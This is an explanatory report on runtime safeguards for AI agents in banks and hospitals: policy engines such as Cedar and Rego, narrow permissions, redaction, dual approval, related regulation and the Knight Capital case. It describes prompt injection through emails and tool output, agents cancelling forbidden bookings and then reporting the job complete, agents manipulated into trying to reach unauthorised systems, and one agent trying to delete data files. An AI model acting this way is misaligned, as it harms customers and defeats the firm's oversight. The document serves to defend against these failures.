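# Policy-as-code, permissions and dual control as runtime safeguards for AI agents in regulated settings

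## How an AI agent acts, and where its actions can be checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as looking up a record, sending an email or posting a payment. A person or firm gives it a task, which it carries out over many steps, and the model chooses the operation to run at each step. Agents in banks, hospitals and other regulated firms can now move money, change records and read personal data. Somebody may still catch a chatbot's mistake about a bank's rules, but an agent that makes the same mistake may have sent the money before anyone notices.

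A firm can apply four safeguards while an agent is working. It can use a program to check each of the agent's requests against written rules, and it can give the agent narrow permissions. It can also use software to remove personal data before the model receives it, and require a person, or two people for the most serious actions, to approve a request before it takes effect.

Runtime safeguards determine what happens to a request after a model makes it. Developers also train models to ignore malicious instructions and test them with simulated attacks before release, which affects how often a model makes a bad request. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty runtime mechanisms, including policy-as-code (rules about what is allowed, written in a language that a program evaluates) and authorisation of tool use. Ansari rated both as deployable now because the large providers already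 offer them, but this rating covers only availability. Ansari also scored each mechanism against adversaries of different strength and role, including a dishonest operator, and judged each of these two adequate in only two of the nine cases that applied.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make it act, a developer surrounds it with ordinary code, which Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call the harness: everything that executes between one call to the model and the next. The harness starts by assembling a prompt. This contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool on offer, and the user's message. Then a cycle begins:

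1. The model reads the prompt and produces a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation with given arguments, for instance `issue_refund` with an account number and an amount.
2. The harness parses the request and runs the operation on the real system.
3. The harness adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model reads the prompt again, now longer, and produces the next tool call, or a final reply that ends the cycle.

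When Google introduced version 2.0 of its Agent Development Kit in 2026, it gave the example of one such agent, which handles refunds for a shop. The agent has five tools, and its system prompt lists five steps to follow strictly: check the purchase history, check the refund policy, issue the refund if the customer is eligible, email the customer, and close the ticket. Only the prompt keeps those steps in order. In Google's hypothetical figures, a business process run this way 100 times might come out exactly right 95 times, and in the other runs the agent might skip a step or dismiss a failure as irrelevant. Google's remedy is to fix the order in code and leave the model only the parts that need judgement, which works when someone can map out the process in advance.

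The gap between the cycle's first two steps matters most for safety. The model never accesses the ledger directly. It produces a request as text, and other software can check that request before carrying it out.

### One refund, followed along its path

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and issues refunds. The agent may refund up to $500 on its own. A refund above $500 needs approval from one employee, and a refund above $10,000 needs approval from two. A customer writes that a hotel charged her card $740 twice, and asks for one charge to be refunded. A safeguard can intervene at four points as the agent handles her request.

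1. Before her message reaches the model. She has typed in her full card number and her date of birth, and the agent needs neither if the bank already knows who is writing. Redaction software can remove or replace them. It can do the same again when the account records come back from the lookup, and when the harness writes its log.
2. After the model has proposed the refund and before anything has happened. By now the agent has looked up the account, found the two identical charges and produced a call for a $740 refund. A policy engine, a program that takes a request and the rules and answers allow or deny, can examine the call here. Because $740 is more than $500, the agent may not go ahead alone.
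3. While the harness holds the request. An employee looks at it and approves or rejects it. Had the hotel double-charged a wedding party $14,000, two employees would each have had to approve.
4. At the payment system itself. The refund tool has to present a credential, and the bank decides beforehand what the credential permits. This one might allow credits to the account of the customer in the conversation and no transfers to other banks. If everything upstream has failed, the payment system can still refuse.

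A Fortune (2026) article on shopping agents argues for that last place. At checkout, the retailer checks a signed record of what the customer authorised, so a ban on buying stops the purchase even if the agent's software has wider access to the account. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed industry specification, similarly treats the execution of an action as the stable security boundary, whatever model or framework a firm uses.

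### Why a rule in the prompt does not bind

The easy alternative is to write the limits into the system prompt and rely on the model to follow them. According to *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into checks, firms do this with agents that operate payment and booking systems, so compliance depends on the model's reasoning.

The bank's prompt includes the sentence "Never refund more than $500 without approval." The harness only passes this sentence to the model, along with the customer's message and the list of transactions. The instruction makes an over-limit refund less likely, but if the model still produces a call for a $740 refund, the harness runs it because the call is well-formed.

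*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured this kind of failure on τ²-bench, a simulated airline help desk. The agent has the airline's policy in its prompt, but some of its tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error. For example, an agent could cancel a booking that was non-cancellable under the policy and then report the job complete. The agent was also inconsistent, with an average success rate of 29.6% but success on all five attempts at only 8% of the tasks.

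Reddy and colleagues then placed four small programs between the model and the tools. Each program read the proposed call and the current booking data, and rejected calls that broke one rule. Success rose to 42.0%, and a separate set of runs reproduced the gain almost exactly. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this test had only five runs per task and was not replicated. The programs rejected at least one call in 43 of the 250 GPT-5.2 runs. Some of those rejections may have been mistaken, since one of the four programs had been right only 5% of the time with the smaller model. Still, the results suggest that using a stronger model does not eliminate the problem.

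Rules in prompts help. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compared agents with and without an organisation's rules in the system prompt, and violations fell from 286 to 122 (41%) of 300 risky cases. The test withheld facts that an agent would have needed to apply the rules, so some of the remaining violations reflect missing information. A bank's agent, which can see the amount of every refund, should do better. The bank could only learn how much better by testing, and the result might not last. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, call system prompts "soft constraints" whose effect can change unpredictably when the developer moves to a new version of the model.

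Long tasks add a further weakness because many harnesses replace the older parts of an overlong prompt with a summary, which can leave out a limit the user stated early on. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such summaries kept, on average, 17% of users' constraints. They also cite a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness and so depended on the model alone to follow them.

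Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this practice "Pretty Please" enforcement. She objects to it for rules that are already precise, such as a $500 limit, which a program can check by comparing two numbers. She accepts rules in prompts as guidance, and for some rules she sees no firmer option. Nobody has a deterministic test for flattery, for example, so a firm that wants to stop an agent from flattering customers has to rely on methods that work only some of the time.

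### Prompt injection

Besides making mistakes of its own, the agent may be misled by something it reads. Prompt injection is text that the agent reads and mistakes for instructions. The text can be in an email, a web page, an uploaded file or the output of a tool, and whoever put it there does not need any access to the bank's systems.

The weakness arises because the bank's instructions and the customer's message reach the model as parts of one input. Developers can mark where each part begins and ends, and train the model to respect the marks. But *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) acknowledges that current language models do not rigorously separate the parts. The loop increases the risk because each pass brings in new material that could lead the agent astray.

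Models have become much harder to mislead, especially through direct attacks. In August 2026 OpenAI added prompt-injection results to its documentation for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of attacks typed straight into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attack was hidden in content that an agent processed, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% for two sibling models.

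A rate of 3.77% means that about one attack in 27 succeeded in OpenAI's tests. It does not predict what share of a bank's incoming messages would cause trouble, because most customers are not attackers. But an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, which is a crude assumption, about eighteen would give even odds of at least one success. That may be tolerable for an agent that drafts replies, but it is a poor basis for a spending limit on an agent that pays out money.

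An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a request to "email Mike about the project update", where the agent picks the wrong Mike and sends him confidential information. Checking the action itself avoids having to determine which kind of error led to the request. For example, a $740 refund is over the limit whether the agent misread the policy or somebody tricked it.

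### Principles from the 1970s

Engineers dealt with untrustworthy programs on trusted machines long before language models. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not protect against a legitimate user who wrote programs to get around the controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the reference monitor, a solution worked out by a panel of specialists. Whenever a program tries to use another program, data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user's programs may do.

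Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worthless.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and someone then has to examine it just as strictly.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

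He applied them to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system was running, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

A language model told to enforce its own refund limit does badly by the same standard, because text it reads can change its behaviour and no one can analyse the model completely. A short program that compares the refund amount with $500 can meet all three requirements, provided that the agent cannot edit the program and no other route leads to the payment system. Anderson's concept also assumes that the system has correctly identified who is making the request, which is a separate problem for agents.

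*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, and runtime safeguards for agents rely on four of them.

Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since. At the bank, an employee's approval of a $740 refund in the morning should not let a second refund through in the afternoon.

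Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions its job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The refund agent needs to read transactions and post credits. It doesn't need to change a customer's address or open an account, so it should not have permission to do either.

The $10,000 rule applies the principle of separation of privilege. A two-key lock is more robust than a one-key lock because different people can hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to R. Needham and mention bank safe-deposit boxes as a familiar use.

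Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses any action that no rule permits. The argument for this is that people soon complain about a rule that wrongly refuses requests, while a rule that wrongly permits them may go unnoticed for a long time. Reddy and colleagues made the opposite choice in their airline test. If a checking program crashed, the harness recorded the error and let the call through, so that a bug in the checker would not block legitimate work. This is harmless in a simulation, but a bank that did the same would pay out unchecked refunds until the checker was fixed.

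## What regulators ask of firms that deploy agents

Most official texts that mention AI agents are guidance, so a firm breaks no law by ignoring them, though its supervisor may ask why. The binding rules are mostly older and do not mention agents, but they apply to any software a firm uses to move money or open a patient's file. A bank deciding whether two people must approve its agent's $14,000 refund will find suggestions in the guidance, but its binding duties are stated in more general terms.

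### The Financial Stability Board's draft

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters. Its decisions have no legal force. In June 2026 it put out a draft for consultation, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which offers firms a menu of twelve practices. These range from board oversight to the management of suppliers, and a firm is supposed to apply them in proportion to its size and to the risk of each use. For agents, the draft includes the following controls:

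- The firm defines which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval first. The second group includes high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people originally gave the agent.
- It gives agents and their sub-agents the minimum permissions their tasks require, and gives each agent its own identifier.
- It limits an agent's contact with outside systems, data and other agents until it is confident that the agent can handle them safely.
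- For financial transactions, especially with customers' money, it requires human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) above a certain value. It also restricts agents' direct access to payment systems and keeps an audit trail of their transactions.

The last item comes closest to the bank's refund rules, but the draft sets no amount. Because it allows either human approval or dual authorisation, one approver would be enough even for a $14,000 refund. The draft is stricter than the bank on payment systems. It suggests that a person should carry out the payment, whereas the bank's agent holds a credential and pays refunds of up to $500 by itself. But the FSB presents all these controls as steps that some firms take, so a bank could adopt the audit trail and the value threshold and leave out the restriction on payment systems.

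The first item has a different weakness, which is that it calls for a firm to define prohibited actions but doesn't specify how to enforce the prohibition. A sentence in the system prompt would satisfy its literal wording. Since a model may fail to follow that sentence, a firm that takes the item seriously also needs a check outside the model.

The draft distinguishes several forms of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person approves every decision, which the FSB considers suitable when accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. A "human on the loop" steps in periodically or when something looks wrong. A "human in command", the form the FSB has in mind for agents, decides how much autonomy the system gets and what its limits are. The refund agent would combine all three. Managers set the $500 limit, employees approve anything above it, and someone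 monitors the small refunds that go through automatically.

Whichever form of oversight a firm picks, the FSB wants overseers to have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests looking into cases where people always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, since they may have stopped checking. It also wants an AI system to be monitored after launch by staff who didn't build it.

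The draft suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and its own assessment of whether it succeeded. The record of tools and data is the most trustworthy because the harness can write it as each call happens, whereas the model generates the reasoning and self-assessment, which may be wrong. Tool records also help staff notice when an agent strays beyond its task. For example, if the refund agent starts reading mortgage files, staff can see this in the log even if the agent never mentions it.

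Approvals and logs depend on the firm knowing who is acting. The draft describes a scenario that a British industry group added to its library of test exercises in 2026. In it, an attacker uses AI to bypass a financial firm's controls, create staff accounts and use them for theft and fraud. A bank that relies on employees to approve payments would want to run that exercise, because its approval rule works only if every staff account belongs to a real employee.

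### What changed in the final version

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, describes two changes that affect agents.

First, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The June draft already mentioned approval for high-risk actions, but its rule for payments depended on the amount, which is a crude measure of risk. A $300 refund to an account that a customer added ten minutes ago may deserve more attention than a $3,000 refund to the card used for the original payment. A bank that follows the final guidance would have to consider where the money is going and whether the bank could get it back, as well as the amount.

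Second, the FSB dropped a draft recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt human-resources controls to them as their numbers grew. It warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This seems right. A bank can trust an employee with broad access partly because the employee understands what the bank would object to and could lose their job over it. An agent may not understand this and has no job to lose, so the bank has more reason to restrict what the agent can do.

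DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that a large life insurance company found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files. The tests show that the agents could attempt such actions, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

The twelve practices remain voluntary, as DIGIT also reports, and the FSB expects larger institutions and those using AI in critical functions to do more. Neither news report mentions dual authorisation, the restriction on payment systems or audit trails of transactions, so the safest course is to cite these three measures as proposals from June.

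Industry groups wanted to keep the practices voluntary. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and other capital-markets firms, asked in its July response (GFMA, 2026) that the practices not become prescriptive. JPMorgan Chase argued that a firm should assess an agent's risks before deciding which controls the agent needs. The bank acknowledged risks such as unauthorised actions, exposure of sensitive data and disruption to connected systems, and its proposals include circuit breakers and ways for people to override an agent.

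This flexibility makes sense because an agent that only summarises research needs no payment controls, and a rule written for today's agents could soon be out of date. But the firm that wants to deploy an agent also decides how risky the agent is. If the firm underestimates the risk, every control based on that assessment will be weaker. A supervisor can correct for this, but only by examining the firm's reasoning one agent at a time.

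### Britain applies the duties it already has

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, has also published guidance rather than separate rules for AI. *AI in financial services* (October 2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision and from schemes in which firms test AI with its help. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out expectations for agentic products in financial services. It is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This matters because a customer's agent may come from a technology company that the FCA does not authorise.

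The Mills Review, a study for the FCA of how AI will change retail financial services, is behind this approach. Slaughter and May, a law firm, reports that the review considered the existing framework broadly fit for purpose for now and foresaw no separate AI rulebook. However, according to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), the review said the FCA should still help lay the foundations for agents in finance, including permissions, authentication, data access and consumer control.

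Two existing sets of binding duties matter most in the meantime. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that Jessica Rusu, an FCA official, named the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty as the rules the regulator would apply to agents.

Under the senior managers regime, firms assign areas of the business to named executives, and the FCA can take action against an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. If the refund agent starts overpaying, the executive responsible can't simply blame the model. Records of the limits the bank set, the tests it ran and the requests its software refused would help show that the executive took reasonable steps. The regime does not require a policy engine, but one with good logs would produce much of this evidence.

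The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, so the bank has a reason to care about false denials, which are legitimate actions that a safeguard blocks. A refund agent that refused every doubtful request would never overpay anyone, but it could leave customers waiting weeks for money they were owed. The bank would miss this harm if it counted only the bad payments it had stopped.

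It is unclear how many firms already face these questions. The Bank of England and the FCA published their third survey of AI in British finance in November 2024. According to the law firm BCLP, the survey found that 75% of firms were using AI and another 10% planned to within three years, but most uses were of low importance to the business. Foundation models, the broad class that includes language models, made up 17% of uses. Some automated decision-making was involved in 55% of uses, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

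That 2% is probably out of date. The survey came before most banks had tried agents, and it covered every kind of AI, including fraud-scoring models that take no action. The Star reports that by December 2025 British banks led their European rivals in trialling agents for customer-facing tasks. The same article quotes the research firm Gartner, which expected 40% of financial firms to be using agents by the end of 2026, and more than 40% of agent projects across all industries to be cancelled by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value. The results of the regulators' fourth survey, which the law firm Latham & Watkins expected in 2026, should give a better picture than either forecast.

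### Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary, cross-industry *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework first recommends limiting an agent's risks before launch by restricting the tools and data it can reach. It also recommends that organisations choose checkpoints where a person must approve actions, such as those that are high-stakes or irreversible, and add technical controls and monitoring. Irreversibility is a useful test because it covers actions with no monetary value, such as permanently deleting a customer's records, which a dollar threshold would miss.

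The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* in November 2025. They cover agents along with other AI and ask for human oversight, testing and monitoring in proportion to the risk. The authority's guidelines carry more weight than the FSB's menu but less than a legal requirement. A bank that departs from them commits no offence, though the authority may take the departure into account when it judges how risky the bank is.

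### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes duties backed by fines, but the main ones on logging and human oversight cover only "high-risk" uses. The developer of a high-risk system must design it to record events automatically and to let people oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

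These duties generally do not require a person to approve each action, although the Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. For most high-risk systems, a firm could comply by letting the system act while a competent person with the power to intervene monitors it.

The Act classifies a use as high-risk according to its purpose, regardless of how autonomous the system is. In finance, high-risk uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, even though it pays out money without human approval. It probably would if the bank let it decide who qualifies for a larger overdraft, because that involves judging creditworthiness. The Act is therefore a poor guide to which agents most need runtime safeguards.

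Under the Act as adopted, the duties for these listed uses apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A firm should check the amended text before relying on the original date.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to EU banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is less prominent but comes closer to covering the refund agent. It requires firms to limit access to their data and systems to what legitimate and approved functions need. This makes least privilege a legal duty, with no exception for access by an AI model. A bank that gave its refund agent an administrator's credential would have trouble complying, even if the agent behaved well.

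### Patient records in the United States

American hospitals face a similar duty under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule sets a "minimum necessary" standard, under which hospitals, insurers and contractors must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the health information the purpose requires. A hospital must also identify which groups of its workers need access to which categories of information, and under what conditions.

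An agent that books appointments needs a patient's name, contact details and the type of visit, and perhaps a note that the patient uses a wheelchair, but not ten years of test results. The easiest lookup tool to build might return the whole chart and leave the model to pick out the relevant lines. The hospital would then have used far more information than booking requires, even if the agent ignored most of it. A tool that returns only the four fields avoids this problem. The standard therefore affects how each tool is designed as well as which tools the agent gets.

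The standard does not apply when a provider requests records to treat a patient, so an agent helping a doctor obtain a patient's history from another hospital is less restricted than the booking agent. The standard still applies to access within a hospital, even for treatment. Properly de-identified data falls outside the Privacy Rule altogether.

HIPAA's Security Rule adds technical requirements for electronic records. Systems that hold patient data must allow access only to "persons or software programs" with access rights, and the hospital must be able to record and examine activity in them. This wording long predates language models but fits agents well. The hospital has to grant the agent access as a program in its own right, and the required examination would be much harder if the log attributed every lookup to the doctor who switched the agent on.

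Neither rule specifies an exact set of fields for any task. Under "reasonable efforts", the hospital decides what booking an appointment requires, and somebody then has to turn that decision into permissions that software can enforce.

### An automatic check on every order

The market access rule for American stockbrokers, Rule 15c3-5, goes further than any of the texts above because it requires software to check a request before it takes effect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule in November 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without the broker checking them first. A faulty trading program could then do a great deal of damage before anyone at the broker knew.

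The rule applies to brokers' own trading as well as their customers'. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to do several things before an order goes out:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject orders whose price or size is out of bounds, and orders that appear to be duplicates;
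- block orders in securities that the customer or broker may not trade;
- restrict the trading system to people and accounts that the broker has approved.

With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't supply or adjust the check on its own orders. The broker must review their effectiveness regularly, and its chief executive must certify compliance every year.

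In AI-agent terms, the broker must run a policy engine on every order and place an enforcement point in front of the exchange. The SEC requires the check but lets the broker set the thresholds, much as a bank chooses its own $500 limit.

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's enforcement order of October 2013, Knight was updating the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and routed them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained a function unused since 2003, and the update reused the signal that had once switched this function on. Years earlier, Knight had also moved the code that stopped the function once it had filled an order.

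When trading opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

Knight had controls, but they were in the wrong places or could not stop orders. It checked orders as they came in from customers, and those were fine, but it had no adequate check at the last point before the exchange, after its own software had multiplied them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main tool for monitoring positions relied on people watching a screen. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the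 error, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

The SEC found that Knight had violated the market access rule. It was the agency's first case under the rule, and Knight paid $12 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which had forced Knight to seek a rescue from investors within days.

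The case involved ordinary software, but it bears on where to check an agent. If the bank checks only the customer's message, it repeats Knight's mistake, because a reasonable request can still lead the agent to issue the same refund fifty times. Each refund might even be under $500. The bank needs to check what is sent to the payment system, with a limit on the total that can stop a payment automatically.

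The SEC also criticised how Knight installed the update. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. Software changes were rare enough for dual control, and a second person comparing the eight servers might have caught the missing code before the market opened. During the 45 minutes of trading, the server produced orders far faster than a second approver could have read them, so the orders needed an automatic check.

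## How a policy engine checks each request

An automatic check of the kind Knight Capital lacked has two parts. An enforcement point between the agent and its tools holds each request until a policy engine decides whether the rules allow it. This split goes back at least to XACML, an access-control standard from 2003, which calls the two parts the policy enforcement point and the policy decision point. A textbook from Manning calls XACML the first policy language standard and lists verbosity and complexity among its problems. Newer policy languages are easier to read but keep the split.

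The bank could instead write the $500 limit into the refund tool's code, which works well for one rule and one tool. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes the problems that arise as rules multiply: programmers drop a "not" or nest conditions wrongly, auditors have to read application code to find out who may do what, and a new type of user can require edits in many places. With policy-as-code, the application contains one call to the engine that stays the same when the rules change, and the rules are in separate files that compliance staff can read and test.

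### One check, step by step

The agent has found the customer's two identical hotel charges and produced a call to `issue_refund` for $740.

1. The enforcement point intercepts the call. It may be part of the harness, or a separate gateway on the route from the agent to the tools.
2. The enforcement point assembles a request for the engine. In Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource (what the action affects) and the context (a record of any other facts the rules need). Here the principal is the refund agent, the action is `issue_refund`, the resource is the customer's account, and the context includes the amount.
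3. The policy engine evaluates the rules against the request and answers allow or deny. The engine is ordinary software, so the same request, rules and data produce the same answer every time.
4. The enforcement point carries out the answer. It passes an allowed call to the refund tool. If the answer is deny, it returns a refusal to the model where the tool's result would have gone.
5. The software logs the request and the answer.

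The refusal in step 4 becomes part of the prompt, and the model then chooses what to do next. If the refusal includes a reason, the agent can tell the customer that the refund needs approval. It might also look for another way to issue the refund. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents, which answers a denied call with an instruction not to retry it by other means. The model may ignore that instruction like any other, so the enforcement point has to check the next call just as strictly.

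### Cedar's decision rule

Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. Two policies are enough to express the bank's limit and one exception to it:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 500 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when { resource.frozen };
```

The first policy lets the refund agent issue refunds of up to $500. The second blocks refunds to frozen accounts, whoever asks for them. The engine evaluates both policies and combines the results by a fixed rule, which Cedar's documentation gives in three steps:

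1. If any `forbid` policy applies to the request, the answer is deny.
2. Otherwise, if at least one `permit` policy applies, the answer is allow.
3. Otherwise, the answer is deny.

So a request passes only if some `permit` applies and no `forbid` does. The order of the policies makes no difference.

| Request | `permit` policy | `forbid` policy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 to an open account | applies | does not apply | allow |
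| $740 to an open account | does not apply | does not apply | deny |
| $90 to a frozen account | applies | applies | deny |
| $90 to an account whose record has no `frozen` field | applies | error | allow |

When a policy causes an error, as in the last row, Cedar skips it and decides using the others. Its designers considered denying the request instead, but worried that an application with 100 working policies might refuse everything because the 101st had a fault. Skipping a faulty `permit` is safe because it can only take access away, but skipping a faulty `forbid` can allow a request that the policy was meant to block. Here, the refund goes through although nobody knows whether the account is frozen. Cedar reports the error along with its answer, so the bank can program the enforcement point to refuse any request that produced one. The bank can also give Cedar a schema, which describes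 the fields in each kind of record. Cedar's validator then checks the policies against the schema and catches most such mistakes before the policies go live.

The engine can't check whether a policy matches what the bank intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less", but the condition in the code is `amount < 500`, so the engine would deny a refund of exactly $500. This mistake does little harm, but Cedar would evaluate a dangerous one the same way. Cedar's security documentation makes the language's developers responsible for correct evaluation and its users for correct policies. Translating a written rule into a correct policy is hard enough to need its own methods.

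### Cedar and Rego

The main alternative is Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent (OPA). Rego is more general. Cedar has `permit`, `forbid` and the rule for combining them built in, whereas a Rego author defines a value, often named `allow`, and writes the rules that determine it. The author must also add a line such as `default allow = false` to deny requests by default.

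This freedom makes some mistakes easier. Microsoft's tutorial *OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends* includes a Rego policy with three rules named `allow`. The first lets any agent search the web, and the second lets administrators do anything. The third, under a comment about blocking file deletion unconditionally, sets `allow` to true for every tool except `file_delete`. Rego treats rules with the same name as alternatives, so a request needs to meet only one. The third rule therefore lets every agent use every other tool, including one that runs code, and the second still lets administrators delete files. In Cedar, a single `forbid` on file deletion would have the intended effect.

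Cedar doesn't prevent every such mistake. The same tutorial has a Cedar example that ends with `permit(principal, action, resource);`, which cancels denial by default because it permits any request that no other policy forbids.

Rego can express more in return. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes how to use OPA with a popular toolkit for building agents. The harness passes the whole conversation history to the policy, so a rule can add up an agent's spending or block its second irreversible action. A Rego rule can also query another service during evaluation, for example to look up an employee's role. Cedar has no general loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) calls it "stateless by design". A bank using Cedar to cap daily refunds needs other software to keep the running total and put it in the context.

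Cedar's restrictions let a tool translate policies into logical formulas, which a solver uses to search every possible request for one that would get different decisions under two versions of the policies. This took 75 milliseconds on average on the sample applications of Cutler and colleagues. They know of no earlier authorisation language that can be translated exactly into formulas a solver can always decide. Teams using Rego can run automated tests, but these cover only the cases that someone thought of.

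AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop whose policy permits bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. Somebody edits the exception so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. The longer condition looks stricter, but it narrows the exception, so the new policy permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old one refused. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive. In the "$500 or less" example, it would find that `<` and `<=` differ at exactly $500, but a person would still have to say which one the bank meant.

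Amazon's engineers have also used formal verification on Cedar itself. They modeled the language in Lean, a proof-checking language, and AWS reports proofs that the model denies by default, lets `forbid` override `permit`, and gives the same answer whatever order the policies are in. Customers run a separate program written in Rust. The engineers test it by giving the program and the model the same random inputs and comparing the answers, which provides strong evidence, but not proof, that the two agree. As of 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved on paper that the translation for the solver was correct and were still working on the proof in Lean. None of these proofs covers the enforcement point or whether the facts in a request are true.

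*Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar*, published by Styra, the company that created OPA, criticizes Cedar for offering an official library only in Rust. OPA can run as a server that a program in any language can query. Rego and Cedar can both express a $500 limit, so for the bank's refund agent the choice depends more on what else the bank wants to control. Cedar suits it better if staff often change the rules and want to know the effect of each change, while Rego suits it better if the rules depend heavily on earlier events.

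### A gateway from Amazon

AWS sells a service called AgentCore for running agents. Its policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway receives the agent's tool calls and evaluates each one against Cedar policies before letting it reach the tool. The check runs outside the agent's code, so a security team can adjust a limit without changing the agent. Once a customer attaches a policy engine, the gateway refuses every call that no policy permits.

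The gateway also shortens the agent's tool list by leaving out any tool that the policies would always deny. This mainly prevents futile calls, since the gateway would refuse them anyway. AWS argues that an agent can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists, but this overstates the benefit a little, because a model can guess a tool's name or read it in an email.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the policies have also been able to use the results of AWS's content filters since June 2026. These filters look for things such as harmful content and sensitive information. The rule still gives a predictable answer, but that answer is only as accurate as the filter's result.

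AWS announced a related service, Greenlight, on 1 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, reports that the service is in preview and keeps agents within limits a company defines.

### A library from Microsoft

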